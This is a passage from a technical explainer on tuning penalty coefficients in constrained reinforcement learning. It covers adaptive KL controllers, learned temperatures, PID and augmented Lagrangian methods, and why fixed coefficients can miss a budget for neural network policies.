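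$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\, e^{\alpha(\mathrm{KL} - \varepsilon)} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \log\beta \leftarrow \log\beta + \alpha\,(\mathrm{KL} - \varepsilon)$$

Gradient descent on g as a function of log β would include an extra factor of β that both rules leave out, because the chain rule makes that slope β times g′(β). Leaving it out changes the length of the step, but not its direction or where the search stops.

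Percentage steps are convenient because the matching β scales with the reward. If all rewards in the two-answer example are divided by ten, the additive rule with η = 1 keeps overshooting and never settles. A multiplicative rule behaves as before, apart from the time it takes to reach the smaller β.

Ziegler's controller also departs from the dual update in two ways. The first is that β can never reach zero. In theory, the multiplier is zero if the best policy leaves some of its budget unused. Ziegler's rule keeps shrinking β instead, so it treats the budget as a target to be spent. A designer who means "at most 10 nats" will get about 10 nats for as long as more divergence brings more reward, however little. (The dual update also spends a budget in that case, but it can switch the penalty off completely when there is nothing left to gain.)

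The second difference is the clipping, which makes a divergence ten times the target raise β by the same 2% as a divergence 20% above the target. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double, because 1.02³⁵ is about 2, and about as long to halve. This keeps the multiplier slow relative to the policy, but it also slows the response to a sudden jump in divergence. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reuses the rule with K = 0.2, which cuts the doubling time to about 18 updates.

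### The controller on the two-answer example

Suppose β starts at 1, the target is 0.33 nats, and the agent switches to the tilted policy for the current β immediately after each update. Ziegler's controller then produces these values:

| Updates | β | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 27 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

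For the first 27 updates, the divergence is more than 20% below the target, so β falls by the maximum of 2% each time. After that, the steps shrink, and near the end each update removes about 13% of the remaining error. PPO's rule would halve β once, from 1 to 0.5, and then stop, because it would leave any β between about 0.34 and 0.66 unchanged.

If we raise the target to 0.8 nats, which is above this example's maximum divergence of ln 2, the agent can never reach it, so the error stays negative. Once the divergence is close to its maximum, β shrinks by 1.3% per update, and after 1,000 updates it is below one millionth. With the additive dual update and η = 1, β reaches zero on the third step and stays there.

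The agent gives the good answer almost every time under either rule, so the tiny β does no harm at first. But if the designer lowers the target to 0.33 nats, Ziegler's controller takes more than 600 updates to raise β back to about 0.5, and the penalty has practically no effect for most of that time. *PowerGenie* avoids this problem by keeping β between a fixed minimum and maximum.

A real language model approaches the tilted policy gradually. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a known reward function, so they could estimate the best achievable reward at each divergence by reweighting many samples from the original model. After 2 million training episodes, the trained policies still earned well below that reward, though longer training closed most of the gap. A controller can therefore hold the divergence at its target while β differs from the true shadow price.

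### Learned temperatures

Two methods widely used in robotics also automatically adjust a multiplier, called the temperature. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO; Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) replaced a KL penalty with a budget because the relative scale of reward and divergence is arbitrary. In each round, MPO tilts the current policy toward actions with higher Q(s,a), the estimated long-term reward of action a in state s. The temperature is the β that minimizes a dual function much like the one in relative entropy policy search. Unlike that method, MPO takes the states from past data as given and uses a separately learned Q, so it can score many possible actions in each state without trying them in the environment.

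The formula for the tilted policy is exact, so the slope of this dual is also exact for every β, up to sampling error. MPO can therefore adjust the temperature before the policy adapts. Abdolmaleki and colleagues then train a neural network to imitate the tilted policy, with a second KL limit for that step. As in PPO, both limits restrict the change per round, not the distance from the original policy.

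Several later methods also solve a dual for the temperature, including *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018), *V-MPO* (2019) and *SPO* (2024).

Soft actor-critic limits how predictable the policy may become. It adds α times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the reward. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, point out that a poor choice of α can drastically reduce performance. They therefore set a target for the average entropy and let the algorithm adjust α. With entropy H(π) and target H̄, the dual update is

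$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \alpha + \eta\,(\bar{H} - H(\pi))\big)$$

If the policy becomes too predictable, α rises. Haarnoja and colleagues found that this adjustment largely removed the need to tune hyperparameters for each task.

A common entropy target for a robot with m action dimensions is −m (entropy can be negative for continuous actions). If each action dimension ranges from −1 to 1, the uniform policy has an entropy of m ln 2. Requiring an entropy of at least −m is then the same as setting a KL budget of m(1 + ln 2) relative to the uniform policy, or about 1.69 nats per dimension.

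*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the search as solving for the policy at a fixed temperature (the multiplier), then improving the temperature. Practical versions of soft actor-critic alternate between small updates to the policy and the temperature. Unlike MPO, they measure the entropy of a policy that is still learning, so the temperature has to change slowly.

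### What recent training recipes do

Few recent recipes for language models use an adaptive controller. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert says that practice has returned to a small fixed β or, for many reasoning models, no KL term at all. The open-source codebase open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05. TRL, a popular library, included Ziegler's controller until its developers removed it in a rewrite.

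According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. He attributes the change partly to the use of rewards from programs that check results, such as whether a math answer is correct. A policy is much less likely to exploit errors in these rewards than in a model of human preferences. However, when Lambert and his colleagues trained an agent to use a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0.

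Divergence still matters in these recipes, but developers now measure it from the model that generates the data. In long tasks with many tool calls, that model can differ from the one in training because it is slightly out of date or runs on different software. Newer methods ignore tokens on which the two models disagree too much. This limit is closer to PPO's per-update target than to Ziegler's budget.

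Some methods replace the KL penalty even when the reward is a model of human preferences. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) adjust the reward to allow for errors in the reward model. They use KL divergence only to decide how large an error to allow for.

Other recipes keep the KL term but don't regulate the measured divergence. ARES, for example, bases its KL coefficients on difficulty. Chen and colleagues also compute a multiplier in ARES for the number of tokens about which the model is highly uncertain. This multiplier is the batch average of that number minus a target, divided by the variance, or zero if the result is negative. But they define the target as the same batch average, so the multiplier is always zero unless the target comes from an earlier batch.

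Dong and colleagues still use a true KL budget in robot control. They fine-tune pretrained policies with the additive dual update, including the cutoff at zero, and use a moving average of the divergence to reduce noise. On 50 simulated tasks, their method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 46% for the best of six alternatives. In a separate test with a budget of 0.1 nats, it kept the divergence close to the limit throughout training.

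In the same test, a version that added the KL penalty to the training loss drifted well above the budget, even though it also adapted its multiplier. Dong and colleagues explain that a strong learned reward signal can outweigh a penalty in the loss. Their own method builds the multiplier into the process that generates actions, so raising it pulls the policy directly toward the baseline. In theory, a multiplier that keeps rising would eventually outweigh any bounded reward signal. The drift suggests that the multiplier rose too slowly or that the policy didn't fully respond to it.

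## Why does the coefficient oscillate, and what does PID control change?

Dual ascent often gets close to the right multiplier without settling on it. The cost swings above and below the budget, and the multiplier follows a quarter of a cycle behind. An example with a single number shows why these swings happen and why a term proportional to the current overshoot stops them.

### A frictionless spring

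Suppose the agent chooses one number x, and its reward and cost both equal x. With a budget of d, the best choice is x = d, and the shadow price is 1. The agent climbs the Lagrangian x − λ(x − d) in small steps while dual ascent adjusts λ with step size K_I. If we treat the steps as continuous, the rates of change are

$$x' = 1 - \lambda, \qquad \lambda' = K_I\,(x - d)$$

Let e = x − d be the overshoot. Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

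$$e'' + K_I\, e = 0$$

The overshoot obeys the same equation as a weight on a frictionless spring, so it oscillates forever, with a period of 2π/√K_I. The multiplier is a running sum of past overshoots, so it rises as long as the cost is above the budget. It therefore peaks just as the cost returns to the budget, and the cost then falls well below the budget.

If K_I is 0.01 and training starts at x = d with λ = 0, the cost swings 10 units to either side of the budget and λ swings between 0 and 2. Over a full cycle of 63 time units, the cost averages d and λ averages 1. Quadrupling K_I halves the size and period of the cost's swings but doesn't end them. Real training takes discrete steps, and the order of the updates matters. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that alternating updates keep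 the swings bounded in problems like this one, while simultaneous updates make them grow.

Now add a term proportional to the present overshoot:

$$\lambda = K_P\, e + K_I \int e\, dt \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e'' + K_P\, e' + K_I\, e = 0$$

The new term acts as friction. The swings die out for any positive K_P, and they disappear entirely once K_P reaches 2√K_I, which engineers call critical damping. With K_I = 0.01 and the same start, that value is 0.2:

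| K_P | Largest overshoot | Time until the cost stays within 0.1 of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Never |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 94 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 65 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 230 |

A large K_P keeps the overshoot small but makes the last part of it disappear slowly. The proportional term alone also can't bring x down to the budget. If K_I is zero, x settles where K_P·e = 1, which is 1/K_P units above the budget.

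### Where damping comes from

The general version is due to Platt and Barr (1988), and Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, extend it. Let θ be the policy's parameters. For a constraint that must hold with equality, the plain method gives

$$\theta'' + A\,\theta' + K_I\,(C - d)\,\nabla C = 0, \qquad A = \lambda \nabla^2 C - \nabla^2 R$$

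The damping matrix A is the negative of the Lagrangian's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The sign is reversed because the policy maximizes the Lagrangian. Platt and Barr showed that if A is positive definite, meaning that the Lagrangian curves downward in every direction, training converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint.

In the spring example, reward and cost are linear, so A is zero. If the reward is 10√x instead, the damping at a budget of 4 is 0.31. That is enough to prevent oscillation when K_I is 0.01, but not when it is 0.1.

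The proportional term changes the damping matrix to

$$A + K_P\, \nabla C\, \nabla C^{\top}$$

The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it never reduces the damping. However, it acts only on parameter changes that alter the cost. A neural network's Lagrangian may curve upward in a direction that leaves the cost unchanged, and the proportional term doesn't help there.

A KL budget has some damping of its own because the divergence curves upward. In the bell-curve example, a budget of 2 nats has a coefficient β of 0.5. If the agent shifts the mean of its policy, the damping equals β, and the plain update oscillates near the solution only if its step size is above about 0.016.

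### The PID algorithm, line by line

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. At each iteration, the algorithm of Stooke and colleagues measures the average cost C of the current policy and computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta &\leftarrow C - d \\
D &\leftarrow \max(0,\; C - C_{\text{prev}}) \\
I &\leftarrow \max(0,\; I + \Delta) \\
\lambda &\leftarrow \max(0,\; K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D D) \\
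C_{\text{prev}} &\leftarrow C
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line computes the current overshoot. The second computes the latest rise in cost, set to zero if the cost fell, so that this term resists increases without slowing decreases. The third adds up the overshoots and keeps the sum from falling below zero. Otherwise, a long period under the budget would build up a negative sum that later violations would have to cancel before the penalty could return. The fourth line combines the three terms and prevents the multiplier from being negative, and the last stores the cost for the next round. Setting K_P and K_D to zero leaves the plain dual update.

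In the spring example, a derivative term with K_D = 3 and no proportional term reduces the first overshoot from 10 units to 5, but the swings then continue at that size. Cost measurements in reinforcement learning are noisy, so Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms and compare costs 15 iterations apart.

They also rescale the policy's gradient:

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big(\nabla R - \lambda \nabla C\big) = (1-u)\,\nabla R - u\,\nabla C, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

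Because of the division, the weight on the cost gradient rises only from 0.5 to 0.99 when the multiplier rises from 1 to 99. Otherwise, the cost part of the step would become 99 times as large, which can destabilize training.

An optional second rescaling multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, ‖∇R‖/‖∇C‖, so that the designer doesn't have to rescale every controller gain along with the rewards. In tests with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, it made the learning curves nearly identical. But with this rescaling, the multiplier is no longer the shadow price. When the budget binds at an optimum, ∇R equals the shadow price times ∇C, so the ratio is itself the shadow price, and the rescaled multiplier settles near 1 for any budget. To recover the price, the designer has to multiply the rescaled multiplier by the ratio.

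### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot crosses an arena to reach goals or press buttons. Touching a hazard adds to the cost, and hazards often lie on the way to the goal. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The team trained with PPO, using separate critics for reward and cost, and updated the multiplier once per batch of about 13,000 steps.

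With the plain update, most environments showed oscillation or an overshoot that was slow to settle. In one run, Doggo had to press buttons with a cost limit of 200 per episode. Its cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the spring example. PID control damped the oscillation and kept the cost near its limit. In the same environment, a proportional gain of 1 also damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100 and 150.

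Next, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in four environments, with cost limits of 25, 50, 50 and 200 and four runs per setting. Under the plain update, raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster, as the spring equation predicts, until they vanished, but the reward also fell. At K_I = 0.1, the multiplier jumped between extremes, so the agent spent many updates learning almost nothing about the reward. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, the oscillations mostly shrank to the noise level at K_I values above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1.

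Stooke and colleagues measured safety during training by adding up the overshoots of all iterations. For K_I below 0.1, proportional control reduced this total in all four environments. It also reached combinations of high reward and low total overshoot that no setting of the plain update reached. In separate runs, they raised the cost limit partway through training, for example from 10 to 35. The derivative term made the cost climb to the new limit more gradually and overshoot it less.

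The experiments used only four runs per setting, but the improvement appeared across robots and over a wide range of K_I. The damping analysis covers only smooth, noise-free dynamics, and Stooke and colleagues left a more rigorous analysis of the new terms to future work.

### The same resting points by another path

PID control is still dual ascent in one sense: the two rules stop at the same places. Suppose the policy and the multiplier no longer change. The derivative term is then zero. The sum I can stay constant only if the cost equals the budget, or if I is zero and the cost is below the budget, in which case λ is zero as well. Either way,

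$$C \le d, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,(C - d) = 0$$

and no small change to the policy raises the Lagrangian to first order. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which also hold wherever the plain update comes to rest.

PID control changes the path λ takes. Suppose the budget is 50 and the cost has just fallen from 80 to 60. With K_I = 0.01, the plain update raises λ by 0.1 because the cost is still too high. A controller with K_P = 0.1 also subtracts 2 because the cost fell by 20, so λ drops by 1.9. If the policy has fully adapted to the current multiplier, this is a step uphill on the dual function, which the plain update would never take. Sohrabi and colleagues argue that such early braking prevents overshoot.

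### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian, a method from 1969, damps the oscillation by adding a quadratic penalty with weight c to the policy's objective:

$$L_c(\pi,\lambda) = R(\pi) - \frac{1}{2c}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \lambda + c\,(C(\pi)-d)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big]$$

Its policy gradient is ∇R − max(0, λ + c(C − d))∇C. The policy update therefore uses λ plus c times the current overshoot as its multiplier, which is proportional control with K_P = c.

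Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that this equivalence is exact for equality constraints, where both methods produce the same sequence of models from matching starting points. For budgets, the cutoffs at zero make the paths differ, but the paper proves that both methods have the same resting points and that the same ones attract nearby training runs, provided that no binding budget has a multiplier of zero.

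They also prove that a large enough proportional gain turns every well-behaved local optimum of the constrained problem into such an attractor, including optima where the plain update cannot settle. The oscillations near that optimum disappear once the gain exceeds a finite threshold. But if the gain is too large, some errors shrink much more slowly than others, as in the last row of the table above. The threshold depends on the solution, so designers still have to tune the gain.

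By the same equivalence, the quadratic penalty and the method of Stooke and colleagues have identical damping matrices. Their multiplier already contains the proportional term, and the match appears once we write that term out separately. Stooke and colleagues had thought that the quadratic penalty adds an unwanted second-derivative term that their method avoids.

The theorems assume one gradient step on the policy per multiplier update. With several steps, only the first follows the augmented Lagrangian, and the rest follow the ordinary Lagrangian with the multiplier fixed. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit quadratic penalty in that case. The Safety Gym agents took eight gradient steps per multiplier update, so the theorems don't strictly apply to them, although Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien cite those experiments as explained by their theory.

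The quadratic penalty also breaks ties between policies on straight stretches of the frontier. At the matching multiplier, the augmented Lagrangian subtracts (c/2)(C − d)² near the budget, so the policy whose cost equals the budget is best. Unlike a KL penalty, the quadratic penalty does this without giving up reward.

### Smoothing, and why momentum makes it worse

Deep learning optimizers often use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Sohrabi and colleagues explain why momentum works badly for multipliers. Their controller, nuPI, applies the proportional term to a moving average of the overshoot, and they prove that two common momentum methods are special cases of it, usually with a negative proportional gain. For Polyak momentum with a coefficient of 0.9 and step size α, K_I is 10α and K_P is −90α. In the spring equation, a negative K_P makes the swings grow.

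For quadratic problems with equality constraints, they also prove that changing K_P can make the system's oscillations grow, fade over time or not occur at all. Their other evidence comes from supervised learning. In one test, they trained an image classifier that could keep at most 30% of each layer's connections. The plain update overshot, leaving layers between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below the limit. With nuPI, layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 84.1% for the plain update. In a fairness task with noisy constraint measurements, the proportional term amplified the noise and made the multipliers unstable without smoothing.

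### Guarantees for the final policy

In the spring example, the policy is almost always over or under the budget, but its average over a cycle matches the budget exactly. Many convergence proofs guarantee only this kind of average, taken over random draws from all the policies that training produced. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a single draw may violate the constraints badly. In practice, designers use the last policy, which these proofs don't cover.

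Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy from their augmented Lagrangian method comes within ε of the best reward and of satisfying every constraint. The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ policy gradient evaluations, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many. The proof covers policies stored as tables and a simple class of policies built from fixed features. For neural networks, they have only experimental evidence, and they report results comparable to those of established methods on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym.

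In a second paper from the same group, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduce the work by adding an entropy bonus, which leaves a single best policy for each multiplier, and shrinking the multiplier slightly at every update. With one policy update per multiplier update and an accurately solved first policy problem, the work needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε^3.5, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error then takes about 11 times as much work. With K policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, so letting the policy adapt more fully brings the exponent closer to 2. Unlike most earlier proofs, this one doesn't require that training can start in any state.

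### Other remedies from 2026

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines a multiplier λ that responds fully to the current policy. If λ is limited to between 0 and a maximum, the value that minimizes the Lagrangian for a fixed policy is 0 when the cost is under the budget and the maximum when it is over. The multiplier in Safety Gym behaved much like this when K_I was very high.

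Yu and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve, which can start to penalize cost before the average reaches the budget. For tabular policies with an entropy bonus, they prove convergence if the policy and the multiplier don't react too strongly to each other. But the point they converge to can differ from the constrained optimum unless the designer sets a parameter using the best multiplier, which is unknown beforehand. The proof doesn't cover their neural version, which they tested on HASARD, an image-based benchmark. It earned more reward than a human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the average cost budget.

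Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, study constraints that must hold in every state. In this setting, a neural network supplies a different multiplier for each state, and an overshoot in one state spreads to similar ones. They add a quadratic penalty and train the network toward a computed target. They prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions and show experimentally that training becomes more stable. They criticize PID control for lacking guarantees and for often failing to beat the plain update. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien had already provided some guarantees for the version without a derivative term, though most hold only near a solution.

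Two other works use PID control to adjust β. *Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) trains a model to examine images and videos with tools such as zooming and text recognition. A PID controller kept the average divergence per token near 0.15 nats, with a permitted range of 0.10 to 0.20. When Zhou removed the safety controls while the model continued training at test time, the divergence rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. This shows that limiting divergence is valuable, but not that PID control works better than a simpler rule.

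*Forecast Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Electricity Load Scheduling* (2026) uses PID control for PPO's per-update KL target, in a system that schedules electricity use on dairy farms. It reports smoother convergence, an experimental result. Its rule adds all three PID terms to the previous coefficient, whereas Stooke and colleagues recompute the multiplier from them:

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \beta + K_P\, e + K_I \textstyle\sum e + K_D\, \Delta e\Big)$$

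Because β accumulates these additions, the term labelled proportional acts as an integral term, the term labelled derivative acts as a proportional term, and the term labelled integral is accumulated twice. In the spring example, this rule is stable only if K_D times K_P is greater than K_I, so without the derivative term any positive K_I makes the swings grow. The spring example is only a rough guide to PPO, which measures divergence afresh from the previous policy at each update. But gains that work in one version of PID control may not work in the other.

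## Why can the match fail for neural network policies?

A well-tuned controller can keep a neural network policy's cost at the budget. But if a designer uses the final multiplier as a fixed coefficient in a new run, the new policy may have a very different cost. There are three possible reasons. A different policy may score better under that coefficient than the one the controller found. Training may reach different policies from different starting points. Or training may end before it reaches the best policy for that coefficient.

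### A correct price that selects the wrong policy

Degrave and Korshunova showed in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021) that adjusting the weight in a sum of two losses can fail to produce any balanced trade-off between them. Ramirez and colleagues adapted this to a problem with one variable, minimizing cos x subject to a limit on sin x, with x between 0 and π/2. In terms of reward, the agent picks x, earns 1 − cos x and incurs a cost of sin x. These give the steepening frontier v(d) = 1 − √(1 − d²).

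Suppose the budget is 0.5. Reward rises with x, so the agent should spend the whole budget, which puts it at x = π/6 with a reward of 0.134. The multiplier is the λ that makes the slope of the Lagrangian zero there:

$$\sin x - \lambda \cos x = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \tan\frac{\pi}{6} \approx 0.577$$

Now remove the budget and charge the agent a fixed coefficient:

| x | Cost | Reward | Score at λ = 0.577 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 2 |
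|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π/6 | 0.5 | 0.134 | −0.155 | −0.366 | −0.866 |
| π/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.423 | 0 | −1 |

With a coefficient of 0.577, the best choice is π/2, which uses twice the budget. Ramirez and colleagues prove that no other coefficient works either, because the best choice is π/2 for any coefficient below 1 and 0 for any above 1, and the two tie at exactly 1.

The multiplier 0.577 is still correct. Raising the budget from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the best reward by 0.00585, close to the 0.00577 predicted by multiplying 0.577 by 0.01. But the multiplier only reflects how π/6 compares with nearby points. A coefficient selects π/6 only if π/6 has a higher penalized reward than every other point, including distant ones, and no coefficient can achieve this on a frontier that steepens.

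Minimizing the dual function doesn't recover the price. For this problem,

$$g(\lambda) = \max(0,\; 1 - \lambda) + 0.5\,\lambda$$

which is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.5. The duality gap is therefore 0.366. With no gap, the minimizer of the dual function is the frontier's slope. Here they are two different numbers, 1 and 0.577, and neither selects π/6.

The point π/6 solves the budgeted problem even though it has the lowest score of all at its own multiplier, because the budget rules out every larger x and every smaller x gives less reward. The Lagrangian allows larger x but subtracts a penalty. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien note that a constrained optimum can lie at a point where the Lagrangian curves upward, as long as it does so only in directions that change the cost. That condition holds here because x is the only variable, and moving it either way changes the cost.

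### How much damping does it take?

The damping formula shows what happens when training adjusts x and λ together. The second derivative of the reward is cos x and that of the cost is −sin x, so the damping at π/6 is

$$A = \lambda\,(-\sin x) - \cos x = -0.289 - 0.866 = -1.155$$

Negative damping amplifies any small disturbance. The step size of dual ascent doesn't appear in the formula, so changing it can't make the point stable. A proportional term adds K_P times the square of the cost's slope, which is cos²(π/6) = 0.75. The total is positive if

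$$K_P > \frac{1.155}{0.75} \approx 1.54$$

For a budget d, the threshold is (1 − d²)^(−3/2), which is about 1.02 at d = 0.1 and about 12 at d = 0.9.

Ramirez and colleagues tested eight budgets from 0.1 to 0.8 with a PI controller whose gain was well above the threshold for each budget. The controller reached the right x every time. They report that plain gradient updates would oscillate without settling.

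These guarantees are local. The augmented Lagrangian with weight c has a local maximum at π/6 once c exceeds 1.54, but π/2 still has a higher score until c reaches about 4.6. At exactly π/2 the slope of the cost is zero, so if an agent starts there, the multiplier has no effect on its gradient, however large the multiplier grows.

Although the controller succeeds, its multiplier still isn't usable as a fixed coefficient. The controller settles at λ = 0.577 and x = π/6, but if the designer then freezes λ and keeps training, the slightest disturbance sends x to one end or the other. In a follow-up post, Degrave and Korshunova tested a method they had found in various papers, which is to solve for λ first and then train with it fixed. It worked when the frontier had the right shape, but when it didn't, some runs ended far over the limit.

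The same problem arises on a smaller scale when the policy takes several gradient steps per multiplier update. In this example, every step after the first pushes x away from π/6.

### Does this happen in reinforcement learning?

The agent in the example must choose a single value of x. If it could choose 0 or π/2 by tossing a fair coin, its average cost would be 0.5 and its average reward would also be 0.5, almost four times the reward at π/6, and the gap would disappear. The zero-gap theorem guarantees this for any constrained MDP that meets its conditions, provided the agent can use every possible policy. With a neural network, the gap depends on how closely the network can approximate the policies that close it.

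Paternain and colleagues measure this with the largest error in any single state. Call it κ. For every policy π, the network must have some setting θ of its parameters such that, in each state, the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities add up to at most κ:

$$\max_s \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big| \;\le\; \kappa$$

Errors accumulate, because an agent that acts differently also ends up in different states. Each step adds at most κ to the difference between the two distributions over states and actions. At step t, counting from zero, the difference is therefore at most (t + 1)κ. Discounting and averaging over all steps gives a bound on the difference between the occupancy measures:

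$$\sum_{s,a} |\rho_\pi - \rho_\theta| \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,(t+1)\,\kappa \;=\; \frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

With κ = 0.01, the network picks a different action in at most one step out of 200, but if the discount factor is 0.99, the occupancy error can still be as large as 1. The largest possible difference between two distributions is 2, which occurs when they don't overlap. The bound reaches 2 at κ = 0.02, so it no longer rules out any occupancy error.

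To turn this into a bound on the duality gap, Paternain and colleagues tighten the budget slightly, take the best unrestricted policy for the tighter budget and let the network imitate it. The imitation may cost a little more, but it still fits the original budget. The loss of reward comes partly from imperfect imitation and partly from the tightening, which is charged at the shadow price. For one cost, with rewards of size at most B_r and costs of at most B_c per step, this gives

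$$\text{gap per step} \;\le\; (B_r + \lambda' B_c)\,\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

where λ′ is the shadow price at the tighter budget.

Paternain and colleagues state this bound for the discounted total reward, but the total is 1/(1 − γ) times the average per step, so the bound needs the same factor again. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step in a safe room and loses 1 point per step forever after leaving it. The lowest probability of leaving that its network can represent is 0.005 per step, so κ is 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the best unrestricted policy earns 100 points and the best policy the network can represent earns about 34, a loss of about 66. The printed bound allows a loss of only 1 point, while the bound with the extra factor allows 100.

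If rewards lie between −1 and 1, costs are at most 1 and the multiplier is 1, the bound on the gap at κ = 0.01 is 2 points per step, the whole range of the reward. At κ = 0.0001, it is 0.02. For long tasks, then, the theorem gives a useful bound only if the network is a very good approximator.

### What a larger network buys

A larger network can bring κ close to zero if its output can express any distribution over actions. It can when the agent picks from a list and the network assigns a probability to each item, as language models do with words. Robot controllers often output only the center of a bell curve, and sometimes its width. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are not universal approximators of policies, even if they can approximate any function of the state.

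Extra layers don't help with the cosine example in that case. Suppose the policy is a bell curve over x with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a center m that the network chooses. Away from the ends of the interval, the average reward is 1 − 0.995 cos m and the average cost is 0.995 sin m. This frontier is almost the same as before and bends the same way. A narrow bell curve can cover only one end of the interval, so it differs from the coin-tossing policy by about 1, out of a maximum of 2, whatever the size of the network.

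Paternain and colleagues also ran a small test in which an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, avoiding the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. They made the policy coarser by forcing it to act the same way throughout increasingly large blocks of the map. The duality gap grew, and with the coarsest blocks the agent didn't learn the task. This agrees with the theorem, but the test covered only one task, and its policy was a table of probabilities, not a neural network.

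A small gap doesn't guarantee that a coefficient can hit the budget. If the agent must commit to one of the cautious, middle and bold policies, with costs of 0, 3 and 8, raising the middle policy's reward from 4 to 4.99 shrinks the gap at a budget of 3 from 1 to 0.01. But the middle policy still lies below the line joining the other two, so no coefficient selects it, and the cost still jumps from 8 to 0 as λ passes 1. The small gap limits how far the best reward within the budget can fall below the dual bound, but the cost a coefficient produces can still be far from the budget.

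There is some evidence that weighted sums do well in practice. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), which concerns networks trained on several tasks at once, cites recent experiments in which well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat specialized methods. It says that whether those methods have any inherent advantage is largely an open problem. However, a multi-task network usually has no budget to meet. It can do well on average even when weighted sums cannot reach many trade-offs, but a designer with a budget may need one of those trade-offs.

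### One coefficient, several policies

Gradient training compares a policy only with its neighbors. In the cosine example, the score at coefficient λ has its lowest point at x = arctan λ, if λ is positive, and rises in both directions from there. An agent that starts below this point ends at 0, and an agent that starts above it ends at π/2. If the starting points are spread evenly over the interval, the outcomes are:

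| λ | Dividing point | Runs that end at cost 0 | Runs that end at cost 1 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 16% | 84% | 0.84 |
| 0.577 | 0.52 | 33% | 67% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 70% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 87% | 13% | 0.13 |

Degrave and Korshunova describe this pattern. On such a frontier, tuning the coefficient changes how many starting points lead to each end but never produces a solution between them.

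The last column shows the cost averaged over many random starts. This average falls smoothly as the coefficient rises, and at λ = 1 it equals the budget of 0.5. But each run at λ = 1 either costs twice the budget or does nothing, so a designer who plots only the average could easily think the coefficient is well tuned. Plotting the runs separately would reveal the problem.

Most real frontiers are probably convex in some places and concave in others. Degrave and Korshunova point out that each stretch with the wrong shape divides the starting points into two groups, which end on different sides of it. A coefficient that worked once may therefore fail when a new random seed changes the starting point. A slight change to the coefficient can also move the dividing line past the starting point, so that the next run ends in a distant part of the frontier even with the same seed.

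The path matters even when the gap is zero and the score has no false peaks. Suppose an agent follows the bold policy with probability p and the cautious one otherwise, and a single parameter u sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Gradient training on the penalized score changes u at the rate

$$u' = 8\,(1-\lambda)\,p\,(1-p)$$

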